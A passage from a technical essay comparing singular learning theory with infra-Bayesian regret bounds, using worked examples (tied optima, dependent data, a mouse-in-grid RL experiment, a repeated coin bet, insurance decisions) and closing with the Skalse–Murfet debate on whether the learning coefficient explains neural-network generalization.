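Over n readings, the total extra loss is approximately na⁴/2 − √n·aξ, where ξ is a standard normal variable that summarizes the errors in the east direction. This is smallest at

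a* = (ξ/(2√n))^(1/3),

which shrinks only as n^(−1/6). If ξ = 1, then after a million readings the device's posterior is centred 8 centimetres from the best point, with a standard deviation of half a centimetre. The device has practically ruled out the best point on the road. On a straight road, it would typically be within a millimetre or two by then.

This mistake costs only 0.00002 nats per reading, and the device more than makes up for it by averaging. Its forecast combines the distributions for all the plausible points, and the average of several points on a bend lies inside the bend, nearer to the car. If the posterior variance of a is v, averaging lowers the loss by about v/2, while being off-centre raises it by a*⁴/2. Over many samples, the reduction is on average twice the increase, which gives

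E[G_n] = L0 − Q/(2n^(2/3)), plus smaller terms, with Q = 2^(−2/3)·Γ(7/6)/√π ≈ 0.33.

Here Γ is the gamma function, and Q is the average of n^(2/3)·a*⁴. Watanabe's paper prints a value of about 0.83 because it leaves out a factor of 2^(−4/3).

After 1,000 readings, the averaged forecast is about 0.0016 nats better than p0, and a single point drawn from the posterior is about 0.0016 nats worse. Under the usual formula with λ = 1/4, the averaged forecast would be 0.00025 nats worse than p0. The averaged forecast's advantage depends on how widely the posterior spreads. Raising each likelihood to a power above 2 narrows the posterior enough that the averaged forecast is worse than p0.

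After a million readings, the device is about 49 nats ahead of p0, but p0 is 500,000 nats behind the truth. A learner can therefore beat every distribution in its class and still be almost as wrong as the best of them.

WAIC still works in this example. The training loss and the posterior variance also change at the rate n^(−2/3), and their sum matches the expected loss to that order. Watanabe suspects that a more general law covers both renormalizable and non-renormalizable problems, but he doesn't have one.

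*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls the theory's noise requirement a "mild variance bound". That seems fair if only exact violations count, because a violation requires the road's curvature to match the circle's exactly. If the road had a radius of curvature of 1.01 metres at the best point, the problem would be regular and the usual formula would hold in the limit, but the device would still behave much as described above for roughly the first half-million readings.

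### Two roads at the same distance

The noise condition also fails when different distributions tie for best. Suppose the map shows two straight roads, one a metre north of the car and one a metre south. Their expected losses are equal, but the difference between their losses varies from reading to reading with a standard deviation of 2 nats, so the noise is nonzero even though the signal separating the roads is zero. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) derives the formulas that replace the usual ones in this case.

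Over n readings, the difference in total loss has a standard deviation of 2√n. After 10,000 readings this is 200 nats, so the posterior typically puts nearly all its weight on one road, and chance has decided which. The learner's total loss is close to that of the luckier road, which is lower than nL0 on average. Nagayasu and Watanabe find

E[F_n] = nL0 − μ√n + terms of order log n,

where, for two optima, μ is the standard deviation of the difference on one observation divided by √(2π). For the two roads, μ is 0.80. After 10,000 readings, the term μ√n is 80 nats, while the usual learning cost ½ log n is only 4.6.

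If the expected loss of the next forecast also has an expansion of this kind, its leading correction is −μ/(2√n), or about −0.004 nats after 10,000 readings. This reduction in loss comes from the few samples that leave both roads plausible. With equal weights on the roads, the forecast has one hump on each side of the car, and its divergence from the truth is about 0.13 instead of 0.5. The probability of such a sample falls in proportion to 1/√n, so the reduction shrinks at the same rate.

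Exact ties usually come from symmetry. In Nagayasu and Watanabe's example, the learner fits an S-shaped curve to data that rise, level off and then fall. The curve can follow the rise or the fall but not both, and the two fits are equally good because the data are symmetric.

Near ties are more common and can last a long time. If the southern road is one centimetre further from the car than the northern one, its expected loss is 0.01 higher per reading. The accumulated difference takes about 40,000 readings to match the noise. Until then, the learner may well be confident of the wrong road, even though the best distribution is unique and the usual formula holds in the limit.

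### Observations that depend on one another

Dependence changes how much information a sample contains. Suppose the device on the original straight road stores every reading ten times. After n stored readings it has only n/10 distinct ones, but it treats all n as independent. Its expected excess loss on a fresh reading is about 5/n instead of 0.5/n. WAIC estimates the loss at about 4/n below L0, so the device appears to forecast better than the best point on its road. *On WAIC for Dependent Data* (2026) proposes a version of WAIC that corrects for covariance and runs in linear time.

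Researchers who apply the theory to language models usually avoid the problem by changing what counts as one observation. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), an observation can be a whole sequence, to which the network assigns a single probability. The sequences must be independent, but the symbols within each one can depend on each other in any way. The sample size n is then the number of sequences, not symbols. This approach suits a large collection of separate documents. It doesn't help a learner with one long history, such as the coin tosses in doubling blocks, because the whole history would be a single observation.

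### When the learner's actions produce the data

In reinforcement learning, the learner's own policy affects what it observes. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to this case by treating each episode as one observation. In place of excess log loss they use regret, which here means the best policy's expected return minus the expected return of the policy with parameters w. Their generalized posterior gives a policy a weight proportional to its prior times exp(−nG_n(w)), where G_n(w) is an estimate of its regret from n episodes. (This G_n is unrelated to the forecasting loss above.)

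The episodes come from earlier policies, so a plain average would measure the regret of those policies. Elliott and colleagues therefore reweight each episode. If the earlier policy had a probability of 0.1 of taking the recorded actions and the policy under evaluation has a probability of 0.3, the episode gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3. The environment's probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so the learner doesn't need to know them.

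With this change, the episodes no longer have to come from one distribution, but the theorem still assumes they are drawn independently from a given list of policies. In actual training, each policy depends on earlier episodes, so independence is an idealization.

The theorem has two other important restrictions. The policy class must contain an optimal policy, which is a form of realizability, and no possible episode may earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. The second condition holds in a deterministic environment but can fail when chance affects the return. If a bet pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, its expected return is 0.5, and every win exceeds that. Elliott and colleagues compare this second condition to Watanabe's renormalizable condition and suggest that Nagayasu and Watanabe's work on ties might help to relax it.

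Under these assumptions, the free energy near an optimal policy has the same leading terms as in prediction, with the estimated regret replacing the sample loss. This also holds near a policy that is only locally optimal, if it meets a separate noise condition. As n grows, the posterior should therefore jump from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret.

Elliott and colleagues looked for such jumps in a neural network that moves a mouse through a grid of 11 by 11 cells to find cheese. In their main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The network typically goes through three stages:

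| Stage | Behaviour | Mean estimate of the local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Heads for the cheese wherever it is | 329 |

The estimates are averages over 25 training runs. Regret fell sharply at the transitions while the estimated coefficient rose, as predicted. With some other settings, the network skipped the second stage. The coefficient declined slowly during the third stage, when the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this decline to the network coming to represent the same policy in simpler ways.

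The experiment supports the predicted order of the stages, but it is an easy case for the theory. The grid is deterministic, and the network can represent an optimal policy. The environment also responds to the mouse by a fixed rule, unlike the adversaries and predictors that infra-Bayesianism allows for.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover the experiment, because it describes a posterior and the experiment used gradient-based training. *You Are What You Eat*, a 2025 paper on how data shape AI systems, makes the same point about singular learning theory in general. It notes that the parameters training finds "are not necessarily those that are the most probable according to the posterior", though the theory has been a useful guide in experiments. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* describes a proposal to treat the neighbourhoods a network passes through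 during training as if they were regions of a Bayesian model. According to *Math for AI safety*, a central open question is whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### Is the sample ever large enough?

Even for an exactly Bayesian learner with independent data, the formulas describe the limit in which the model stays fixed and the sample grows. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that they are correct in this limit but argues that realistic networks may never get near it. Neural networks have so many parameters that the terms the theory neglects can be enormous. In the worst case, the sample needed to make those terms negligible grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob concedes that the worst case often doesn't occur in practice, so he doesn't rely on this argument alone.

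He also argues that almost any small change to an exactly singular loss function makes it regular, apart from symmetries that the network's architecture guarantees. A network that only approximates some ideal solution will usually have small discrepancies of this kind. In the limit of infinite data, its behavior would then be close to the regular case, with λ near half the parameter count, even if the network behaves quite differently at every sample size anyone can reach.

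For example, in the version of the device with its position at (w², 1), λ is 1/4 when the car is exactly at the junction. If the car is one centimetre to the east instead, the excess loss at w = 0 is 0.00005, which the device can detect only after about 20,000 readings. Well before that, the device learns as if λ were 1/4, but well after that, λ is 1/2, as in a regular model. The singular formula is a good description for thousands of readings, but the theorem about the limit doesn't justify using it in that range.

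In *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* (2002), Watanabe and Amari had analysed the range in between. Their model predicts a number as a sum of N terms with coefficients ab₁, …, ab_N, plus noise. When a = 0, the values of b make no difference, so the model is singular there. They place the truth at a divergence of c/n from the singularity, which keeps the difference near the limit of what n observations can detect.

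A regular model that learns the N coefficients directly has an expected excess loss of N/(2n). If the truth is exactly at the singularity, the singular model's excess loss is 1/(2n), however large N is. This advantage shrinks as c increases. With N = 2, the singular model does worse than the regular one once c exceeds about 4, and with N = 3, it does worse when c is between about 7 and 23. With N of 4 or more, it does better at every c.

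So a singularity can help a learner even when the truth is only near it, which weakens the objection that exact singularities are rare. But the size of the benefit depends on c, and no single learning coefficient describes it. This analysis also covers only the case where the model can represent the truth.

Watanabe and Amari also found that, in this range, selecting by free energy still picks the smaller model, which always predicts zero. For large n, this happens for every value of c, even when the larger model would forecast better.

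Vaintrob gives two examples of networks for which he thinks the singular approximation fails. One is a network that learns to add numbers on a circle, as on a clock face. A *mean-field* theory, which treats each neuron as a random draw from a common distribution, predicts the Bayesian version of this network well. In that theory, the leading term of the free energy comes from all the neurons together, not from the neighbourhood of any singularity. The coefficient of that term is irrational, whereas λ is always rational.

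The other example is approximating a large matrix by the product of two smaller ones. The *singular values* of a matrix measure how much it stretches space in different directions. The singular-learning formula applies if some of these values are exactly zero and the sample is large enough to distinguish all the others from zero. Vaintrob reports that in trained networks most singular values follow a power law, roughly i^(−α) for the ith value, with α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 101st value is only 0.4% smaller than the 100th, so no natural cutoff separates the large values from the negligible ones. He says even the formula's growth rate for the free energy is then wrong, but he leaves out most of the mathematics.

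Defenders of the theory reply that physicists and statisticians routinely use large-sample expansions, and that only experiments can show when a sample is large enough. Watanabe's matrix experiment supports them, because his formula was accurate with just 200 samples. However, the true matrix had rank 2, so its other six singular values were exactly zero, an assumption Vaintrob disputes for trained networks. Some critics suspect that heavily overparametrized networks already generalize well at sample sizes where the theory's leading terms are smaller than the terms it neglects, but nobody has settled whether this is so.

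One alternative is to take a limit in which the number of parameters grows with the sample size, as physicists do when they study very large systems. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*, doubts that such a limit exists for hierarchical networks, because their parts are not all alike. He considers studying large networks without such a limit an important open problem.

Vaintrob thinks that estimates of the local learning coefficient measure something real, which he would call a heat capacity, and that they are informative whether or not a singularity explains them. Experimenters can test the singularity explanation by changing the temperature or the sample size. If a singularity controls the learner's behaviour, the estimate should stay roughly constant. Vaintrob believes that it isn't even approximately constant in the regimes of interest. If he is right, the rising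 estimates in the mouse experiment could still track the growing complexity of the policy, but they wouldn't be values of λ.

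## One repeated bet analysed both ways

An invented game compares how a Bayesian and an infra-Bayesian agent bet on the same coin. In each of 10,000 rounds, the agent can bet on heads, which pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, or decline and receive 0.4. It sees the result either way. The Bayesian agent considers two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is always 0.3 or always 0.7, and gives each a prior weight of one half. The infra-Bayesian agent considers the same two hypotheses and a partial one, that the probability lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and may change every round.

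### How each agent decides

Each head multiplies the Bayesian's odds of 0.7 against 0.3 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the log odds are 0.847 × (heads − tails). If w is the posterior weight on 0.7, the Bayesian expects a bet to pay 0.3 + 0.4w, which is more than 0.4 when w is above 1/4. The expected payoff is 0.42 when tails lead by one (w = 0.30) and 0.36 when they lead by two (w = 0.16), so the Bayesian bets unless tails lead by two or more. It has no reason to experiment, because it sees every toss and its choices don't affect the coin under either hypothesis.

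The infra-Bayesian agent compares what each hypothesis guarantees:

| Hypothesis | Guaranteed by betting | Guaranteed by declining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Decline |
| Always 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Bet |
| Anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Decline |

Only one hypothesis favours betting, so a crude rule of betting until tails lead by 11 and then declining forever is enough to keep maximin regret low. If the probability of heads is 0.7, the chance that tails ever lead by 11 is (3/7)¹¹, or about 1 in 11,000. Stopping by mistake loses at most 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000, so the expected loss is below 0.3.

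Under the other two hypotheses, the worst coin lands heads with probability 0.3 whenever the agent bets. Tails' lead over heads then grows by an average of 0.4 per round and takes 27.5 rounds to reach 11. Betting loses 0.1 per round compared with declining, for a total of 2.75. A higher probability of heads would prolong the betting but reduce the total loss. The regret is therefore below 3 for every hypothesis in the class.

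This rule doesn't calculate with infradistributions, but it meets the infra-Bayesian standard. Appel and Kosoy's general theorem gives a much looser bound here because it has to cover every finite class, while the crude rule uses the structure of this one. Their bound on the overestimation of rewards is √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))), which is about 540 for 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.001. Allowing for the estimator's possible failure adds another 20, and the decision-estimation term adds more.

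### A fair coin

Suppose first that the coin is fair. Then both exact hypotheses are false, and each diverges from the truth by ½ log(0.5/0.3) + ½ log(0.5/0.7) = 0.087 nats per toss.

The tosses contain no evidence for one hypothesis over the other, but the posterior doesn't stay near one half. After 10,000 tosses, the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails has a standard deviation of 100, so the log odds have a standard deviation of about 85. A lead of six tosses is enough to put one hypothesis above 99%.

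Yang and Zhu (2018) analyse almost the same problem in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, with hypotheses of 0.4 and 0.6, and call it the fair-coin paradox. The table gives the share of runs in which one of the two false hypotheses ends with a posterior above 99%.

| Tosses | Hypotheses 0.3 and 0.7 | Hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6, from Yang and Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 91% |
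| 100,000 | 99% | 97% |

The posterior can also strongly favour the wrong hypothesis when the two are only nearly tied. When Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 with 0.42, that hypothesis is slightly less wrong than 0.6, and the posterior eventually favours it. But after 1,000 tosses, 0.6 still has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of runs. Yang and Zhu suspect that something similar happens when biologists compare evolutionary trees using simplified models of how DNA changes. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites. The tree was biologically reasonable, but Yang and Zhu find such high confidence hard to believe.

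The Bayesian's certainty isn't permanent either. The lead of heads over tails is a symmetric random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often if the game never ends. The Bayesian therefore keeps switching from near-certainty of one false hypothesis to near-certainty of the other, though the waits between switches can be very long. Berk (1966) pointed out in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that a posterior can narrow down to a set of several parameters without ever settling on a distribution over them.

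This reduces the Bayesian's average reward less than one might expect. Every bet on a fair coin is worth 0.5, so someone who always bets would average 0.5. The Bayesian bets in about half the rounds on average, and its average reward is about 0.45. Individual runs vary a lot because long leads are common in random walks. In about a fifth of runs the Bayesian bets in fewer than 10% of rounds, and in another fifth it bets in more than 90%.

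The infra-Bayesian guarantee is only 0.4 because the partial hypothesis is the one true hypothesis in the class. An agent that follows the crude rule typically stops betting within a few hundred rounds and doesn't resume, even after thousands of fair tosses. It averages about 0.42 over the whole game. Only a narrower true hypothesis in the class would justify more betting. For example, adding the hypothesis that the probability stays between 0.45 and 0.55 would raise the guarantee to 0.45, and the agent would have to bet in about half the rounds to reach it.

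### A coin that depends on the agent's choice

Now suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.3 when the agent bets and 0.7 when it declines. Kosoy and Pathak's version of the problem allows this, because the adversary chooses the distribution after seeing the agent's action. An adversary could also predict the Bayesian's choice, because it follows from the past tosses. Appel and Kosoy mention a realistic case of the same kind, an investment system whose opponents learn from its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense.

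While the Bayesian bets, tails become more common until they lead by two. Then it declines, heads become more common, and it starts betting again. The two halves of this cycle are mirror images, so in the long run the Bayesian bets in exactly half the rounds. Its average reward is

½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.35.

That is below the 0.4 it could have had by always declining. No other coin whose probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7 can give it a lower long-run average.

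The Bayesian expects at least 0.42 from every bet it makes but receives 0.3 on average. It never detects the pattern, because neither of its hypotheses allows for one. Heads that occur while it declines to bet raise the posterior weight on 0.7 and lead it to bet again. Overconfidence doesn't cause the shortfall, since the Bayesian rarely becomes certain of either hypothesis. In 57% of rounds, tails lead by one or two and the posterior weight on 0.7 is 0.30 or 0.16.

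The partial hypothesis is true here, since both 0.3 and 0.7 lie in its interval. An agent that follows the crude rule bets for about 28 rounds, loses 2.75 on average compared with declining, and then collects 0.4 per round for the rest of the game. After it stops, about 70% of tosses land heads, but it doesn't resume betting, because the early rounds made a constant probability of 0.7 very implausible and the partial hypothesis still fits all the tosses.

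A Bayesian has several ways to respond, but most of the obvious ones don't help:

- It could learn more slowly, by raising each likelihood to a power below 1. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) reports that this works very well in a deliberately awkward regression problem where ordinary Bayesian updating performs badly. In the betting game, a power of 0.1 only means that the Bayesian stops betting when tails lead by 13 instead of two. It still bets half the time and earns 0.35.
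- It could average over the interval. If the probability is drawn uniformly from 0.3 to 0.7 each round, the result is a fair coin, which the Bayesian can add as a third exact hypothesis. With a coin that really is fair, its average reward then rises to almost 0.5. With the coin that depends on its choice, it bets in about three quarters of rounds and earns only about 0.32, less than before.
- It could add the exact rule, that the probability is 0.3 after a bet and 0.7 otherwise. The problem is then realizable, and the Bayesian soon learns to decline. This requires the designer to think of the rule beforehand, and the adversary may use a different one.

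### A coin with a true hypothesis

If the coin always lands heads with probability 0.7, the Bayesian has a true hypothesis and does very well. Over the whole game, it declines fewer than one bet on average and earns about 0.24 less in total than it would by always betting. The crude rule's expected loss is about 0.27. For the infra-Bayesian agent, the exact hypothesis and the partial one are both true, and the exact one sets the higher standard of 0.7 per round. Including the pessimistic hypothesis in the class therefore barely reduces the agent's payoff.

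The following table gives average rewards per round. The Bayesian is the original one with two hypotheses.

| Coin | Always bet | Bayesian | Crude rule | Infra-Bayesian guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 after a bet, 0.7 otherwise | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The Bayesian earns more than the crude rule when the coin is fair and less when the coin depends on the agent's choice. Which agent is preferable depends on how likely the designer thinks the second case is.

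### Which of these coins singular learning theory covers

The coin that always has a probability of 0.7 satisfies Watanabe's assumptions of independent samples and a single best distribution. The prior puts half its weight on the truth, so the weight on nearly optimal hypotheses never falls below half as the tolerance shrinks, and λ is 0. The Bayesian's expected total log loss exceeds that of someone who knows the truth by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats.

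With the fair coin, the tosses are independent but two distributions tie for best, so the usual formula doesn't apply. Nagayasu and Watanabe's formula for tied optima gives the right leading term. The difference between the two losses has a standard deviation of 0.847 per toss, so μ is 0.847/√(2π) = 0.338. After 10,000 tosses, the hypothesis that fits the tosses better has lost 0.338 × 100, or about 34 nats, less than expected on average. The Bayesian gets this benefit minus about log 2 for its prior. It still loses about 840 nats more than the truth, since each hypothesis on its own is expected to lose 872 more.

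Adding the fair coin as a third hypothesis, with equal prior weights on all three, reduces the expected loss relative to the truth to at most log 3, or about 1.1 nats.

When the coin depends on the Bayesian's choice, the tosses are not independent, because each choice depends on the earlier tosses. Half the tosses land heads in the long run, as with a fair coin, but the number of heads minus the number of tails stays close to −1.5 instead of fluctuating more and more widely. Watanabe's theorems don't cover this case, and treating the tosses as independent samples from a fair coin would badly misdescribe the posterior.

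### Competing with the best fixed action

An agent can avoid the Bayesian's losses in this game without any hypotheses about the coin, partial or otherwise, by comparing the rewards from the two actions. Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, keeps a score for each action based only on the rounds in which it took that action, and gradually favours the action with the higher score. In 10,000 rounds with two actions, its expected total reward is at most about 170 below that of the best fixed action, or 0.017 per round.

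Such a learner's average payoff approaches 0.5 with the fair coin, which is more than the infra-Bayesian guarantee, and 0.7 when that is the true probability. When the coin depends on the learner's choice, betting pays 0.3 on average and declining pays 0.4, so it learns to decline and its average payoff approaches 0.4. Because declining always pays 0.4, a learner that does nearly as well as the best fixed action averages nearly 0.4 or more with any coin.

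The result depends on how the agent scores betting. An agent that instead uses every toss it sees to estimate what betting would have earned goes wrong when the coin depends on its choice, because it credits betting with heads that occur only when it declines. It ends up betting in three quarters of rounds and averaging 0.325. Aryal and colleagues warn of this danger in their own bandit problem, where an adversary could make an arm look attractive and then lower its payoff when the agent chooses it. Their infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by ignoring the arm's record altogether, but in the betting game it is enough to ignore the rounds in which the agent declined.

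So the infra-Bayesian approach has no clear advantage over an ordinary bandit learner here. Any advantage must come from larger problems, where there are too many policies to compare one by one or where decisions have consequences over several steps. In those problems, useful guarantees against the best fixed policy are often unavailable.

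## What each programme means by generalization

A learner generalizes when what it learned from past observations helps it with new cases. Watanabe's formulas measure this by the expected log loss on new data from the same distribution, and Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds measure it by reward.

| | Singular learning theory | Infra-Bayesian regret bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Independent samples from one fixed distribution | Observations from any environment consistent with a true partial hypothesis |
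| Loss | Log loss of a forecast | Shortfall in reward |
| Comparator | The best in-class distribution, p0 | The best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis |
| Average or worst case | Average over samples from q | Average over chance events, worst case over environments |
| Can actions change the data? | No | Yes |
| What the class cannot represent exactly | Adds a fixed gap D(q‖p0) to the loss | Must fit inside a credal set, which lowers the guarantee |

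### Where the two measures agree

The two measures coincide when every hypothesis is exact, one of them is true, and the learner only makes forecasts. We can treat a forecast as an action and its log loss as a negative reward, although Appel and Kosoy's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so we would have to rescale the loss and keep forecasts away from 0. Because every hypothesis is exact, each credal set contains a single distribution, and its worst case is an ordinary expected value. The best action under the true hypothesis is to forecast q, and its expected log loss in each round is the entropy of q. Maximin regret is therefore the learner's expected total log loss minus the total entropy.

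In singular learning theory, p0 equals q when the truth is in the class, so the learner's expected total loss above p0 is the same number. Watanabe gives the leading term of this loss, λ log n, for one truth at a time, while Appel and Kosoy bound the loss for all hypotheses in the class at once.

### Two accounts of one wrong forecast

The accounts differ when no hypothesis in the class is exactly true. Suppose each day has a 30% chance of rain, independent of other days. A Bayesian considers two hypotheses, one that the chance is 45% and another that it is 60%. An infra-Bayesian has one partial hypothesis, that the chance is between 30% and 45% and may change from day to day.

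The Bayesian settles on 0.45, the less wrong of its two hypotheses. The infra-Bayesian also forecasts 0.45, because any forecast below one half does worst when rain is as common as the hypothesis allows, and 0.45 is the best forecast for that case. Both therefore lose an average of 0.658 nats per day, 0.047 more than someone who knew the true chance of rain.

In singular learning theory, the 0.047 is an approximation gap, which more data won't reduce. The learner still meets the infra-Bayesian standard, because its average loss is below the maximum of 0.688 that the hypothesis guarantees.

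If the chance of rain varies between 0.3 and 0.45, perhaps in response to the forecasts, the infra-Bayesian guarantee still holds, but Watanabe's theorems don't cover that case. If it rains on 55% of days, the partial hypothesis is false and the guarantee no longer applies. The Bayesian then settles on 0.6, with a gap of only 0.005 nats, and singular learning theory still describes how the Bayesian converges to that value.

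### Good forecasts and good decisions

A forecast can have a log loss close to the minimum and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a shop can insure each delivery for 50 cents against a loss of $100. One delivery in a hundred goes missing, so insurance saves the shop an average of 50 cents per delivery. The shop's model has two hypotheses, that the chance of a loss is 0.4% or 3%. Their expected log loss exceeds that of the true probability by 0.0032 nats for 0.4% and 0.0092 nats for 3%, so a Bayesian shop eventually settles on 0.4%. It then expects to lose 40 cents on an uninsured delivery and stops buying insurance. Under the 3% hypothesis, which has the larger log loss, it would have correctly kept buying insurance.

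Log loss treats all errors in a probability alike, regardless of which decisions depend on them. It still limits how much those decisions can lose. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the decision doesn't affect the outcome, choosing the best action under a forecast with divergence D from the truth loses at most √(2D) in expected payoff compared with the optimal action. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by their divergence. When the truth is in the class, D shrinks towards zero and the decisions become nearly optimal. Otherwise D stays above zero, and so does the bound. In the shop's case the bound is about $8 per delivery, which is too loose to help someone decide whether to spend 50 cents. If decisions affect the outcome, as they did in the betting game, the bound doesn't apply.

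*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) objects to classifiers that commit to a single estimate, because this ignores the learner's uncertainty about its predictions. It proposes giving each class an interval of probabilities based on the evidence in the training data. If the shop used the whole interval from 0.4% to 3%, an uninsured delivery would cost $3 in the worst case, so the shop would buy insurance, which is the right choice here. If the true chance were 0.4%, the same caution would waste 10 cents per delivery.

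A learner with a reward guarantee can also predict poorly. The shop should buy insurance whether the chance of a loss is 1% or 30%, so it can achieve the best possible payoff without knowing which is right. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm similarly relies on not having to learn about options the adversary never uses. If someone later asks the shop how many parcels go missing, it may be unable to answer despite its good record with insurance.

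### Equal on the training data, different elsewhere

In writing on AI alignment, "generalization" often means how a system behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a network learns to distinguish apples from lemons using pictures in which every apple is red and every lemon is yellow. It could sort them by colour or by shape. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, either rule matches about 90% of them, and no test on similar pictures can show which rule the network learned. A picture of a yellow apple could, because the two rules would label it differently.

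In singular learning theory, both rules are optimal because they give the same distribution on the training inputs, but they may have different learning coefficients. *Patterning* (2026), a paper on choosing training data to shape what a network learns, points out that the local learning coefficient determines which of several equally accurate algorithms the posterior favours.

If the coefficient is 3 near the colour rule and 5 near the shape rule, the posterior odds in favour of colour grow as n^(5−3). Ignoring constant factors, they are about a million to one after 1,000 pictures and 10¹² to one after a million. More data of the same kind makes the learner more certain of the colour rule, whichever rule the designers wanted, and its loss on similar pictures falls as predicted.

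Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues make this problem central to alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. Developers mostly shape a system's behaviour through its training data, for example by having people rate its answers. The data influence what structure develops inside the network, and that structure determines how the network behaves on new inputs. *You Are What You Eat* argues that tests are therefore not enough to show that a widely deployed system is safe.

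They add that even when the data have a single best solution, learning may not reach it, because the posterior can stay near a simpler, less accurate one until the sample is large. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a network might learn a simpler rule that agrees with them in most training cases. Nobody knows how much data would be enough to prevent this in a real system.

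Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment in which the simpler solution was the better one. Researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input. The networks first approached a general method with a low estimated coefficient, then moved to a memorized solution with a higher one. The preference for simplicity helped early in training, but it would do harm in the case Lehalleur and colleagues fear. A low coefficient is evidence about which solution a Bayesian learner will prefer, but not about whether that solution is right.

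Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to answer the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. Tinkering produced the early engines, but as engineers pushed them to more extreme pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents made a theory of heat necessary. The analogy is a good reason to want some theory of generalization before building much more powerful systems. Whether singular learning theory can become that theory is a separate question that was already in dispute.

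### Does the learning coefficient explain generalization?

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had worked on generalization in neural networks, argued in 2023 that singular learning theory doesn't explain why they generalize. His question is why a network with 500,000 parameters can learn to recognize handwritten digits from 50,000 images, even though it could fit the same images with many functions that fail on new ones.

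The answer from singular learning theory is that Bayesian learning prefers simple solutions. *Math for AI safety* makes clear that "simpler" here means a smaller λ, not fewer parameters. Skalse objects that a small λ need not correspond to simplicity in any ordinary sense. His example is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The learner's only data point is f(1) = 1. The curves 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it, and most people would guess the constant. Skalse says that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because setting the other coefficients to zero leaves many parameters free to vary. The learner is therefore biased towards the most complicated of the five curves.

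The details need correcting. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients and the errors are normally distributed, the excess loss behaves like a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient. Each contributes 1/2 to λ, whether the coefficient is a single parameter or a product of several, so λ is 5/2 for all five curves. The curve x⁴ has an advantage only in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The multiplicity affects the free energy through the log log n term, which grows extremely slowly.

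Using f(x) = ax⁴ + b² repairs the example. The learning coefficient λ is then 3/4 when the truth is x⁴ and 1 when the truth is the constant 1. Skalse's general point therefore still holds, because one can choose a parameterization that gives the more complicated curve the smaller λ.

His original polynomial also does badly with one data point, but λ has little to do with it. The prior favours steep curves. If each parameter is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, the coefficient of x⁴ has a standard deviation of 0.58, while the constant term, a product of five parameters, has a standard deviation of only 0.06.

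Daniel Murfet replied that λ was meant to measure only how much it takes to refine nearly correct parameters in a particular model, not the complexity of a function in itself. He then split Skalse's puzzle into the question of how a model with far more parameters than it seems to need can generalize at all, and the question of why neural networks, among all such models, do so well on real data.

Murfet thought that singular learning theory comes close to answering the question about models in general. The remaining doubts concern large samples, the noise condition and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Skalse's polynomial is a good example. Counting its 15 parameters would suggest an excess loss of 7.5/n, but the redundant ones add nothing to the loss, so it is actually 2.5/n. After 1,000 observations that is 0.0025 nats, whichever of the five curves is true.

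But the same formula can't explain why a learner would do better on the constant than on x⁴ after one observation. Murfet agreed that the theory is far from explaining the success of neural networks in particular. It does turn the problem into the question of why λ is low for neural networks on natural data. He also accepted that some popular accounts had left readers thinking the theory had solved more than it had. At the time, he thought the theory was mainly valuable for studying how structure emerges during training.

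Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam questioned Skalse's claim that the theory ignores the prior and the way parameters map to functions, since λ depends on both, as well as on the true distribution. He considers the λ/n law a very satisfying result about generalization, but one that concerns proper Bayesian learning, which deep learning practitioners seldom do. He is right about the mathematics, but the formula doesn't predict how well a network will generalize until somebody calculates λ for that network and true distribution. Theoretical values are known for only a few simple kinds of network.

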